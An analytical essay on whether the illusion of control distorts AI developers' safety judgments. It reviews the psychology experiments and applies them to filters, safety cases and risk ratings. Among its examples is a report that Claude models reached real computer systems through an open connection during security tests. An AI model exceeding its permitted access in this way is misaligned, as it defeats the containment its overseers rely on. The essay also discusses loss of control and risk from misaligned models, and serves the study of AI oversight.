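# The illusion of control and the safety judgments of AI developers

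## What the illusion of control is, and why AI developers might have it

The illusion of control is the tendency to believe that one's own action or choice influences an outcome more than it does. The name comes from Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975). In its six experiments, people became too confident about games of chance when, for instance, they could pick their own lottery ticket. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes an everyday case, in which people hammer the "door close" button in a lift although they know it does nothing.

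To keep a model from causing harm, staff at an AI company train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and test the result before release. After all that work, they will probably feel that they have the model under control. But that feeling may not be evidence of control, since people might feel much the same after putting equal work into safeguards that did very little.

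Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a relevant case in August 2026. From May 2025 it released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. In February 2026, while the filters were still off there, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk "very low". It has since changed that rating to "low", though a later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse.

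Anthropic was wrong about what its safeguard covered, but this alone does not show an illusion of control. According to the company, the contractor platforms were not considered in the February report, and the record would look the same whether the cause was an oversight or too much confidence in the filters. Telling these apart requires a definition of the illusion of control and evidence from settings where people's actual control is known.

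### Two definitions

Langer defined the illusion of control as expecting a chance of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Later writers often define it in terms of influence instead of success. The entry *Illusion of control* in an online guide to behavioural economics, for example, describes an inappropriately high belief in personal influence. Even specialists use the term loosely. *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery*, a study of people who let others play for them, lists definitions from gambling research that range from a belief in skill to rituals for attracting luck.

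The difference between success and influence matters for AI. Suppose a company sells schoolteachers a model for planning lessons, with a filter meant to block dangerous chemistry questions. Teachers hardly ever ask such questions. The developers correctly predict almost no harmful answers, but they credit the filter. Because their prediction was accurate, they have no illusion of control under Langer's definition, but they do under the broader one, since they greatly overestimate the filter's influence. That mistake will cause problems when the company sells the same model and filter to the general public, who ask dangerous questions more often. The broader definition is therefore more useful for judging developers.

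It also fits how psychologists of learning treat the illusion of control, as one case of the causal illusion, which means seeing cause and effect between two unrelated events. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, the events count as unrelated when the outcome is as probable without the supposed cause as with it. In the illusion of control, the supposed cause is one's own action.

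Developers usually have some control, since training and filtering do change what a model does. Clark and Wohl note that skill also affects results in poker and sports betting, so a player who overrates his skill there is not under an illusion of control in the strict sense. A developer's mistake would likewise be to overestimate how much a safeguard does, and showing that mistake would require measuring the safeguard's actual effect.

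That requires some idea of what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control of AI seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say this requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting had disabled both the logs and the blocks, which removed the sensing and intervening parts of the loop.

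### Errors that look similar

The illusion of control is a kind of overconfidence. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) divides overconfidence into three errors that researchers had often treated as one. A team that has built a filter against questions about dangerous pathogens can serve as an example.

- **Overestimation** is overrating one's own performance, ability, level of control or chance of success, like a student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three. The filter team overestimates its work if it believes it has covered nine in ten of the known dangerous topics and has covered six.
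- **Overplacement** is wrongly believing oneself better than others. The team ranks its filter above those of rival companies when it is middling.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure of one's figures. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range contains it less than half the time. The team is overprecise if it puts the filter's failure rate between 4% and 6% after a test too small to support so narrow a range.

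Moore and Healy count an inflated sense of control as a form of overestimation. It differs from other forms because it involves a belief about causes. The filter team has the illusion if it thinks its filter keeps dangerous answers rare, when in fact they would be nearly as rare without it.

Optimism bias is the belief that misfortunes such as illness, divorce or a car accident are less likely to happen to oneself than to one's peers. An AI team shows this bias when it assumes that if a model ever helps a terrorist, it will be another company's. The team can assume this without believing that its own actions are the reason.

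People also come to like what they encounter often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. An engineer who has talked to a model every day for six months may find it hard to think of it as dangerous. Langer's work on familiarity concerned confidence about a chance outcome, which doesn't require liking. The effect of long acquaintance is hard to judge because it also provides information. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included informal monitoring during ordinary internal use among the company's safeguards. Staff who use a model all day may well notice problems, but they may also grow fond of it.

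Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence by the conclusion one wants to reach. For example, a team with a launch next week might read an ambiguous test result as a pass. Motivated reasoning is difficult to establish from the outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. The reviewers may have wanted to clear their queue. But Anthropic also said that it expected to make its monitoring more precise, which suggests that false alarms were common and that dismissing a warning was often reasonable.

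Some psychologists have explained the illusion of control as a way to protect self-esteem. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* counters this explanation with the finding that people develop the illusion even when they only observe others who take a fake medicine and report feeling better, which doesn't put the observers' own self-esteem at risk. Researchers who study learning conclude that the illusion is a by-product of the ordinary way people work out what causes what. If they are right, a developer with nothing to gain from a launch could also have the illusion, and removing commercial pressure would not fully eliminate it.

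Behaviour can also be misleading evidence of an illusion of control. People who refuse to swap a lottery ticket they picked may think it is more likely to win, but Clark and Wohl list other reasons. People value what they already own, they fear they would regret the swap if the original ticket won, and they may value a win more if they caused it. Any of these reasons might explain why a laboratory keeps a filter it built when a better one is available. Studies that ask people how much influence they have are therefore better evidence of the illusion than studies of what they refuse to give up.

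### The judgments at issue

A safety judgment is a developer's estimate of how likely a system is to cause harm, or of how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm, such as training, filtering or monitoring.

Developers must judge how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Anthropic wrote that, without them, its model Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that one judgment about the model's dangers was "much less clear" than for earlier models. Developers must also judge whether the safeguards hold against people who try to get round them, and whether they run everywhere they are supposed to. A third judgment is whether developers could contain or stop a model that misbehaved. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests, through an internet connection that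 should have been closed. Anthropic afterwards said it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Companies often combine these estimates into a verbal rating. In 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. Verbal ratings make it hard to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, because nobody can say how many accidents would show that a rating of "low" was wrong.

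Developers may explain a rating in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is a document of this type. It argues that the risk of harmful actions by the model itself is "very low but not negligible". Much of the evidence for such arguments comes from red teams, which are groups of people asked to find a system's failures before others do.

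### Critch's argument

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* that the illusion of control will impair such judgments. He drafted the passage in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival. It was removed because a prospective coauthor feared that academic AI researchers would not know the psychology, and Critch published it separately some years later.

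Critch was concerned with "prepotent" AI, his term for systems that, once deployed, would transform the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did and that humanity collectively could not stop. He reasoned that without a developed science for recognising such a system, its makers would rely on intuition, which has known biases. He listed several, including optimism bias, the mere-exposure effect and the tendency to persist with a failing project. One reader replied that he had left out the most important one, motivated reasoning. Critch considered the illusion of control "extremely pertinent" because a prepotent system is by definition one that people do not control.

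That last inference shows that the bias would matter a great deal if AI developers had it, but not that they have it. The experiments support a prediction about developers only if five claims are true, and different evidence is relevant to each.

1. *The effect is real.* Critch picked biases that he thought had survived psychology's replication crisis, in which many well-known experiments failed when others repeated them. For this one he cited a 1996 meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of 53 experiments. Games of chance and learning tasks provide the test, above all the larger and more recent ones whose researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance.

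2. *It survives expertise and partial control.* Someone who buys a lottery ticket has no relevant skill and no influence on the draw. AI developers have a good deal of both. The closest comparison is with professionals whose decisions affect their results but do not settle them, such as stock traders.

3. *Its causes are present in AI work.* Langer's experiments concerned choice, familiarity, involvement and competition. *Illusions of Control*, a review article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, adds knowing in advance which outcome one wants, and a focus on success. Developers choose the training methods, live with the model for months, race their rivals and know what they hope the tests will show. A resemblance like this is easy to draw for almost any skilled job, however. Experiments in which people use or configure AI systems are a more direct test, and surveys of developers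 show what they themselves believe about risk and control.

4. *It leads developers to underrate danger.* Critch granted that people can also overestimate the risks of a technology, but did not think this was holding AI back, since researchers were well funded and generally optimistic. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points the other way: people's estimates stick close to familiar numbers, so they give very unlikely disasters too high a probability. The evidence that bears on this is a comparison of developers' safety claims with what happened later, provided that it counts needless alarms as well as missed dangers.

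5. *Institutions do not correct it.* Developers do not judge alone. Colleagues review their work, red teams attack it and outsiders sometimes inspect it. The evidence here comes from research on debiasing (training, procedures or incentives meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment) and from the record of what reviews in AI companies have changed.

The claim about direction has a complication that Critch did not discuss. Moore and Healy report that people overrate their control mainly when they have little, and tend to underrate it when they have a lot. Their theory of why people misjudge their own performance suggests a reason that involves no wishful thinking. In it, a person's estimate is a weighted average of what she expected beforehand and an imperfect impression of how she did:

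estimate = α × expectation + (1 − α) × impression

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose a team expects its filter to stop 90% of dangerous questions, then runs an imperfect test that is accurate on average, and gives the expectation and the test result equal weight. If the filter stops 70%, the team's estimate will average 80%. If it stops 98%, the estimate will average 94%. The team is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, though it reasoned sensibly from what it knew in both. A record of overrated safeguards could therefore result from poor information as easily as from an illusion of control, and better tests would help in either case.

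Some outside checks on developers exist, but people dispute how far they reach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined one part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". In April 2026 Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing severe risks, to let its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request external reviews of such reports. The Next Web reported that the trust had not requested one as of August. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the July incidents. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.

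## Games of chance: choice, familiarity and involvement

Games of chance offer the cleanest test of the illusion of control because nothing a player does affects the result. Langer suspected that people bring habits to these games from tasks that require skill. A shopper who picks her own apples usually gets better ones than the seller would have given her, and she may expect the same when she picks her own lottery ticket. Langer predicted that adding four features of skilled tasks (competition, choice, familiarity and involvement) to games of pure chance would make people too confident.

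| Study | Factor | What Langer varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competition | Whether people cut cards against a confident or a nervous opponent |
| 2 | Choice | Whether lottery players picked a ticket or received one |
| 3 | Choice and familiarity | Whether players had a choice, and whether tickets showed familiar letters or unfamiliar symbols |
| 4 | Familiarity and involvement | Whether people practised a new game first, and whether they played it themselves or through someone else |
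| 5 | Involvement | The time at which ticket holders at a racetrack rated their confidence |
| 6 | Involvement | Whether players learned a three-digit lottery number all at once or one digit a day |

Confidence changed in the predicted direction in all six studies. In Study 1, for instance, people bet more against the nervous opponent, although the opponent's nervousness had no effect on which card came up.

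In Study 2, the best-known one, Langer sold $1 lottery tickets to 53 office workers. She let 27 of them choose their ticket and gave each of the other 26 a ticket that matched one of those chosen. Just before the draw, she offered to buy the tickets back. According to Clark and Wohl, the workers who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

Langer inferred from the gap that choosers thought they were more likely to win. The prize was the $53 she had collected, so each ticket was worth $1 on average. If the asking prices reflected only beliefs about the odds, the choosers thought their chance of winning was about 16%, when it was just under 2%. Few office workers can have believed that, which suggests that something else raised the price.

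In Study 6, Langer offered players not cash for their ticket but a ticket in another lottery with plainly better odds. Of those who had learned their number digit by digit, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of those who had learned it all at once. The digit-by-digit group also said they were more confident of winning. This is better evidence than an asking price because people stated a belief and then turned down better odds.

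### What a refusal to sell shows

The tickets in Study 2 carried pictures of football players, so someone who chose a ticket could pick a favourite player and want to keep the card. People also ask more for a thing once they own it. In an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, students who imagined owning a university mug predicted that they would want $3.73 for it, but asked for $5.40 once they had it. Ownership may explain why even the people who were given a ticket in Langer's study asked for nearly twice what they had paid. It explains the gap between them and the people who chose their tickets only if choosing a thing makes people feel more strongly that it is theirs.

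Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, gave 61 engineering students lottery tickets they had not chosen and offered each a chocolate truffle for swapping with a classmate. Only 25 agreed. When asked directly about the odds, 49 of the 61 said that every ticket was equally likely to win, yet more than half of those 49 refused to swap. Of the 36 who refused, five thought their own ticket had better odds, and four thought it had worse.

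When Bar-Hillel and Neter repeated the procedure with pens instead of tickets, over 90% of students swapped their pen for an identical one and a small coin. Suspicion of the experimenter or the bother of swapping therefore cannot explain much of the reluctance to trade tickets. In a final experiment, students could trade a white lottery ticket for a blue one plus a coin. Of the 32 students whose blue ticket would have a different number, 17 traded, compared with 28 of the 29 who could keep their old number.

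The researchers concluded that people fear they will regret a swap. The evidence for this is partly indirect. Willingness to swap did not vary consistently with whether people would find out that their old ticket had won, and students who expected regret were no less likely to swap than others. Still, the experiments show that people often refuse to swap a ticket even when they know it is no better than the rest. People also tend to expect more regret over their own active decisions, so regret could widen the gap between choosers and non-choosers even if both groups see the odds the same way.

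### Early attempts to repeat the choice effect

The first failures to reproduce Langer's results came within a decade. Clark and Wohl recount that Robert Ladouceur and his colleagues in Quebec ran coin-toss and dice-throwing games in the 1980s and struggled to reproduce her effects on confidence and betting. Their results were inconclusive even with regular gamblers. But when they talked to their participants afterwards, they heard many misunderstandings of chance. They then asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while playing a slot machine or roulette, and classed most of the thoughts about the game as erroneous. People evidently held false beliefs about gambling that Langer's manipulations did not reliably produce.

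In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues replicated Langer's effect in a small study, as part of a debate about how people predict each other's behaviour. They gave 30 people a ticket in a $30 lottery, letting half of them choose from three. Everyone judged the grammar of fifteen sentences and then named a price for selling their ticket. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $6.29 on average, and the rest asked for $1.60.

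Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber then ran four experiments to reproduce Langer's result and this one, and all four failed. Andrew Gelman's blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes their verdict that the effect, if it exists, is "highly volatile". They suspected that other researchers had also failed and never published their results. Gelman, a statistician, thought he had believed the original so readily because it made a convincing story, appeared in a revered collection and fitted the everyday observation that people overestimate their chances.

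Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that successful replications might also have gone unpublished, since a sound failure to repeat a famous result is arguably easier to publish than a success. They also suggested that Austrians, whom Kühberger's group had presumably tested, might differ from Americans. Their best counterexample was a 1975 experiment by Camille Wortman. Wortman told people which of two marbles stood for a prize they wanted and which for one they did not. Either the participant or the experimenter then drew a marble from a coffee can without looking. People who drew for themselves felt that they had more influence over the colour. Wortman measured this feeling directly, but the people who felt more influence had also put a hand in the can, so involvement could be responsible as much as choice.

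*The deployment of personal luck*, a 2002 article by Wohl and Enzle, also reports a positive result on a direct measure. People who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and rated their chance of winning higher.

By then researchers had begun to pool the results. Presson and Benassi published the 1996 meta-analysis that Critch relied on, and Stefan and David published another in 2013. Pooling makes an average more precise, but it cannot show whether a high asking price reflects beliefs about the odds, liking or regret, and it cannot fully correct for unpublished experiments. Settling the matter took larger experiments in which researchers asked participants about the odds and had fixed their analyses beforehand.

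### Seventeen experiments on choice

For *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 such experiments with 10,825 people, most of them recruited online. The researchers expected to find the effect.

In the first experiment, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if a computer drew one of their numbers. On a nine-point scale, choosers rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49, and people given random numbers rated theirs at 5.45. In the third experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a single number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Later experiments used a roulette wheel with colours, odds that were hard to calculate, odds that nobody knew, and identical-looking chocolates that might have different flavours. Across nine experiments, choosers were no more optimistic than the other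 participants.

A measure that never shows an effect may be insensitive, so in Study 10 Klusowski and colleagues gave some people real control. In one version of the lottery, each of six numbers had a 35% chance of winning. In the other, the chances ranged from 10% for the number one to 60% for the number six, and people knew this, so choosers could pick the six. Choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents when the chances were equal. When the chances differed, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20.

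Taking the six raised a chooser's chance of winning from an average of 35% to 60%, but bets rose by only five cents. If bets respond in proportion, an imagined advantage of three percentage points would have raised them by about half a cent, too little for the experiment to detect. The betting studies are therefore evidence against a large illusion, but they don't rule out a slight one.

Studies 12 to 15 could detect a slight illusion of control because they asked for probabilities. A $1 bonus lay in one of several identical boxes, and people estimated how likely their own box was to contain it. With three boxes, people who chose their box gave an average of 35.6%, and people who were assigned one gave 32.1%. The gap was about two percentage points in games with two and four boxes. Depending on the experiment, between 76% and 85% of participants showed no illusion and gave their own box exactly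 the chance it had, so a small minority produced the whole difference between the groups.

The result also depended on how the researchers asked the question. In Study 15 they told people that each of three boxes was equally likely to win. Choosers still gave their box a slightly higher chance of winning than non-choosers did, 35.7% against 33.7%. But when other participants marked their box as more likely, equally likely or less likely to win, 5% of choosers and 7% of non-choosers marked it as more likely.

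### Beliefs that come before the choice

A gap between choosers and non-choosers can arise even if choosing doesn't change anyone's beliefs. Suppose one person in four wrongly believes that the middle of three boxes has a 50% chance and the outer two 25% each, while everyone else gives each box a one-in-three chance. When people choose, the believers take the middle box and report 50%, which raises the average over all choosers to 37.5%. When a computer assigns the boxes, believers get the middle one only a third of the time, so their reports average 33.3%, as do those of the whole group. The gap is about four points, roughly as large as the real one.

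To find out whether this was happening, Klusowski and colleagues had people estimate the chances of all three boxes, some before they had a box, some after choosing one, and some after being given one. The researchers then compared people's highest estimates across the three groups. If choosing creates an illusion, these estimates should be highest among people who have just chosen.

The first two rows of the table show that it was not. In Study 17 it was significantly lower among people who had chosen a box than among those who had received one. In the two experiments, 33% and 26% of the people who did not yet have a box gave the boxes unequal chances, although the instructions stated that the chances were equal.

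| | Before having a box | After choosing | After receiving one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klusowski and colleagues, Study 16: estimate for the likeliest box | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Klusowski and colleagues, Study 17: the same | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |
| Monson and colleagues: people who gave the boxes unequal chances | 20.7% | 22.0% | 22.2% |

The last row comes from *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024), which repeated Study 17 with 3,064 people on another recruitment site and excluded anyone who misunderstood the game. The paper used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The hypothesis that choosing has no effect predicted the data 50 times better than its rival in the comparison with people who had received a box, and 22 times better in the comparison with people who had none yet.

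Monson and colleagues also looked for the source of the false beliefs. They asked participants whether they agreed with superstitious statements, for example that horoscopes are right too often to be a coincidence. Each extra point on this superstition scale raised the odds of giving the boxes unequal chances by about 9%. Gambling in the past year made no difference by itself, but gamblers with more severe problems held the false beliefs more often. This makes careless typing a less likely explanation for the unequal estimates, since it would not obviously be linked to gambling problems outside the laboratory.

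Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they ask whether Klusowski's group had argued against a claim Langer never made. Clark and Wohl think Langer meant only that choice is one of several things that can amplify a near-magical belief that more than chance is at work. Beliefs also guide choices. People who buy real lottery tickets pick family birthdays, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they wrongly think it is less likely to come up.

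The reply is right that the illusion exists, but its claim about choice is weak. Someone who takes the middle box because she thinks it is lucky believes that her choice improved her odds, so she has an illusion of control as defined earlier. But the experiments refute the claim that choosing gave her this belief or strengthened it. "Amplify" is therefore too strong a word for the effect of choice, at least in brief games with small prizes. Real gamblers, who play for hours and care about the result, might still differ, and Monson and colleagues say that people may need more time or engagement before choice has an effect.

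### Familiarity and involvement

None of this is evidence against Langer's other factors, which neither Klusowski and colleagues nor Monson's group tested. Klusowski and colleagues state that competition, familiarity and active involvement might still cause an illusion of control.

Langer studied familiarity with the materials, such as letters instead of strange symbols on a lottery ticket, and familiarity gained through practice. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* describes how she let people practise on a random device similar to a roulette wheel, although practice could not help them predict where it would stop. Both kinds of familiarity last minutes in the laboratory, whereas an engineer's familiarity with a model builds up over months.

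The main follow-up on familiarity, Bouts and Van Avermaet's *Drawing Familiar or Unfamiliar Cards* (1992), found that the effect of familiarity disappears when people attend to the role of chance. This fits Langer's idea that people slip into treating a game of chance as a game of skill, since a reminder of chance should stop them from doing so. It also means that familiarity does not produce a fixed belief about one's powers. However, one card-drawing study is weak evidence for either conclusion, and nobody seems to have tested familiarity on a scale close to that of the experiments on choice by Klusowski's and Monson's groups.

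Researchers have studied involvement more often but have meant different things by it. In Langer's Study 6, the involved players only learned a number over several days. Later researchers usually had people perform an action, such as throwing the dice themselves. Clark and Wohl cite fieldwork from the 1960s in which craps players behaved as though the throw mattered, blowing on the dice and throwing them hard to get high numbers. But Ladouceur's dice and coin experiments, which included tests of this kind of participation, did not reliably reproduce Langer's effects.

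Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens proposed in 2009 that involvement acts on behaviour directly. The title of their article states the finding: *Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game*. A player who throws the dice may bet more because throwing is exciting, without thinking that her throw is any better. If so, larger bets after involvement are ambiguous evidence of an illusion of control, as Langer's asking prices are. Study 6 has less of this problem because the involved players also said they were more confident. But it is a single experiment from 1975, and some players may have kept their tickets because they had already put three days into them.

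Klusowski and colleagues used small prizes because earlier work had found the illusion of control more readily at stakes of 50 cents than at $5. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* notes that the illusion also does not hold up well when people bet on a series of plays instead of a single one.

### From lottery tickets to AI models

Suppose an engineer picks one of two designs for a filter against dangerous questions, and a manager assigns the same design to a colleague on another team. The engineer will probably rate the filter as safer than the colleague will. The box experiments suggest that she already rated it that highly before she picked it, and that picking it did not raise her rating. Her higher rating may also be correct, because filters, unlike lottery tickets, differ in quality. Similarly, people in Study 10 were right to bet more when they could choose a better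 number.

Choice can nevertheless lead to overconfidence in another way. Klusowski and colleagues cite 2018 work by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, which found that people are too optimistic about the options they choose because they tend to choose the ones they have overestimated. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of dangerous questions, and a rough test of either one is equally likely to show 6% or 14%. An engineer tests both and picks the one with the lower result. At least one filter shows 6% three times in four, so the result for the filter she picks will average 8%, two points too low. Her error involves no illusion of control, pride or wishful thinking. A fresh test of the chosen filter would average 10%, whereas a belief created by the act of choosing might well persist despite the new result.

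The games support a weaker prediction about someone who has worked with a model for months. Familiarity might make her treat the model's remaining failures as something she can handle by skill. But Bouts and Van Avermaet's result suggests that this effect would fade when she looks at failure rates, which constantly remind her of chance. The effect would be more likely when she talks with the model and sees one good answer after another, with no percentages.

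Involvement is harder to apply to developers, because their work changes the model, while Langer's players only waited for digits. If Martinez and colleagues are right, long involvement could also make a team more willing to release a model without changing how dangerous the team thinks it is. Asking the team for a probability would then miss the effect. Researchers would have to compare the team's release decisions with those of people who had the same test results but had not built the model.

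The illusion of control tends to fade when people bet repeatedly, and in the laboratory it weakened when a bet rose from 50 cents to $5. These findings have conflicting implications for AI. Developers run thousands of tests of whether a model refuses a dangerous request, which resembles repeated betting. They cannot learn from repeated catastrophes, such as biological attacks, in the same way, so a mistaken sense of control over a catastrophe could last longer. But the stakes are also enormous, which could weaken the illusion.

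## Learning tasks: judging whether one's own action works

Anyone who reads the rules of a lottery can see that players do not influence the draw. Developers have no such rules for their safeguards, so they must work out from experience how much effect a filter has. Psychologists study this kind of judgment with learning tasks. On each of many trials, a participant chooses whether to act and then sees the outcome. At the end, the participant rates how much influence she had.

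*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes a common version of the task. Participants play doctors and see the records of fictitious patients, typically 40 to 50. They decide whether to give each patient a drug and then learn whether the patient recovered. At the end they rate the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The experimenter has arranged the recoveries so that the drug makes no difference, but the participants don't know this.

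Psychologists compare these ratings with the contingency, written ΔP. It is the probability of the outcome when one acts, minus its probability when one does not. Four counts are enough to calculate it:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Action | a | b |
| No action | c | d |

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

If 80 of 100 treated patients recover, and so do 80 of 100 untreated ones, ΔP is zero. The records give no reason to think the drug works, even though 80 people took it and got better. A participant who rates the drug's effectiveness well above zero has an illusion of control.

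People are generally fairly good at judging whether their own actions work. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* notes that their ratings follow quite subtle changes in ΔP. People make errors mainly when ΔP is zero and good outcomes are frequent.

### A filter that makes no visible difference

Suppose a team tests a model in 1,000 conversations and has its new filter switched on in 900 of them.

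| | Went well | Went badly | Share that went well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Filter off | 98 | 2 | 98% |

ΔP = 882/900 − 98/100 = 0.98 − 0.98 = 0

The team has seen 882 conversations go well with its filter running, nine times as many as without it. The count of 882 would be the same if only 80 of the 100 unfiltered conversations had gone well, but in that case the filter would have raised the success rate by 18 percentage points. The team therefore needs the bottom row, the comparison condition, to tell a useless filter from a very good one.

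The bottom row also has too few conversations to show whether the filter works. After two failures in 100 conversations, the true failure rate without the filter could plausibly be as high as 7%. A 95% confidence interval for ΔP runs from about −2 to +5 percentage points, so the filter might still prevent most failures. If the team had run 500 conversations with the filter and 500 without it, and found the same rates, the interval would run from about −2 to +2. A team that keeps a safeguard on almost all the time therefore sees many apparent successes and few cases that could correct a false impression.

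### Frequent good outcomes

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1979. They let students choose in each round whether to press a button, showed them whether a light came on, and asked how much control they had over it. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often regardless of what they did. They were more accurate when it seldom came on.

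Later researchers have found the same effect of frequent success. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* (Studer, Geniole and colleagues, 2020), 99 men tried to light a bulb by pressing one of two buttons, neither of which did anything. The bulb lit up in 25% of rounds for one group and 75% for the other, and the second group rated its control about 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, when the action made no difference to the outcome (zero ΔP), ratings rose with the success rate in both patients with the disorder and people without it.

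Studer and colleagues then had the men compete against a made-up opponent who kept getting better. The men paid an entry fee for each round and could leave whenever they liked. Those who had often seen the bulb light up expected to have more control than the opponent, and they stayed about 18 rounds longer than the other men. But how much control each man thought he had did not explain how long he stayed, so frequent success may have kept the men playing in some other way. An AI team faces a similar change of conditions when a filter that did well on ordinary questions has to deal with attackers who adapt to it.

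*Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* reports a large illusion in people without a gambling problem and a larger one in diagnosed gamblers. Participants chose whether to give an invented medicine, Batatrim, to each of 100 fictitious patients. The medicine had no effect, as 80% of the patients recovered with or without it. The comparison group of 51 ordinary internet users rated its effectiveness at 57.2 out of 100. The 49 gamblers rated it at 70.6, although they gave it about as often.

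Matute and colleagues attribute the effect of frequent success to the weight people give to cell *a*, the cases where they acted and got what they wanted. When good outcomes are common, these cases accumulate whether or not the action works.

### Frequent action

The count in cell *a* also rises when people act often. In the Batatrim experiment, participants who gave the medicine to more patients rated it as more effective (a correlation of 0.42). The correlation alone doesn't show which came first, because people who believe in a medicine will also give it more often. To find out, researchers have to control how often people act.

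Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, did this through instructions. Their participants tried to make flashes appear on a screen by pressing the space bar, which had no effect. The researchers encouraged one group to press often and told the other to test whether pressing worked by doing it on half of the trials. The first group pressed on 65% of trials and rated their control at 30.5 out of 100, while the second pressed on 48% and rated theirs at 26.1. The difference in ratings could easily be due to chance. People who pressed more did report more control, but this correlation has the same ambiguity as the one for Batatrim.

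Matute and colleagues review a drug experiment that provides better evidence. Some participants had only enough of the drug for a few patients, while others had plenty and tended to use it. Those who frequently gave the drug thought it worked better than the others did.

Half the participants in that experiment only watched someone else treat the patients. Whether participants acted or watched affected their ratings less than how often the patients got the drug. In a related experiment, each observer saw the same sequence of treatments and recoveries as one active participant. The observers' illusions were about as strong as those of the people who had made the decisions.

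This qualifies the idea that involvement creates the illusion, at least for this kind of task. Involved people act more, so they see more coincidences. *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* points out that people who act can influence what information they receive, unlike observers. Matute and colleagues advise people with a personal stake to let neutral observers judge, but their own results imply that this would not help much if the observers saw the same lopsided record. A colleague who reads the filter team's 900 filtered conversations may be as impressed as the team is.

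An action's drawbacks matter because they affect how often people take it. In another experiment from the same review, participants could give patients a useless drug that either always caused side effects or never did. They used the harmless version more and believed more strongly that it worked. AI safeguards may work similarly. If a filter annoys customers by blocking innocent questions, its developers have a reason to try switching it off, which lets them see what happens without it. If a filter has no noticeable drawbacks, they may leave it on permanently and never find out whether it does anything.

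### What people get wrong

Part of the illusion comes from how researchers measure it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the right rating for a useless action is 0, so any mistake or hesitation can only raise the average. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) tested how much this matters in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*. They showed 119 people a light and a machine that gave a fictional character electric shocks. The light was on in 75% of cases, and shocks came 75% of the time whether it was on or off. People who could only say that the light caused shocks gave an average rating of 56.8. Those who could also say that it prevented shocks gave an average of 39.3, still far above zero. The Batatrim ratings, which used a scale from 0 to 100, are probably too high for the same reason.

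Ng and colleagues also asked people how many shocks they expected in 100 further cases. With the light on (the top row of the table), people predicted 71.5 on average, close to the true rate of 75%. With it off (the bottom row), they had seen just eight cases, and their average prediction of 44.8 was much too low.

If the filter team made a milder version of this mistake, it might believe that 90% of unfiltered conversations go well, when the real figure is 98%. It would then think that the filter prevents four in five failures, cutting them from 10% to 2%.

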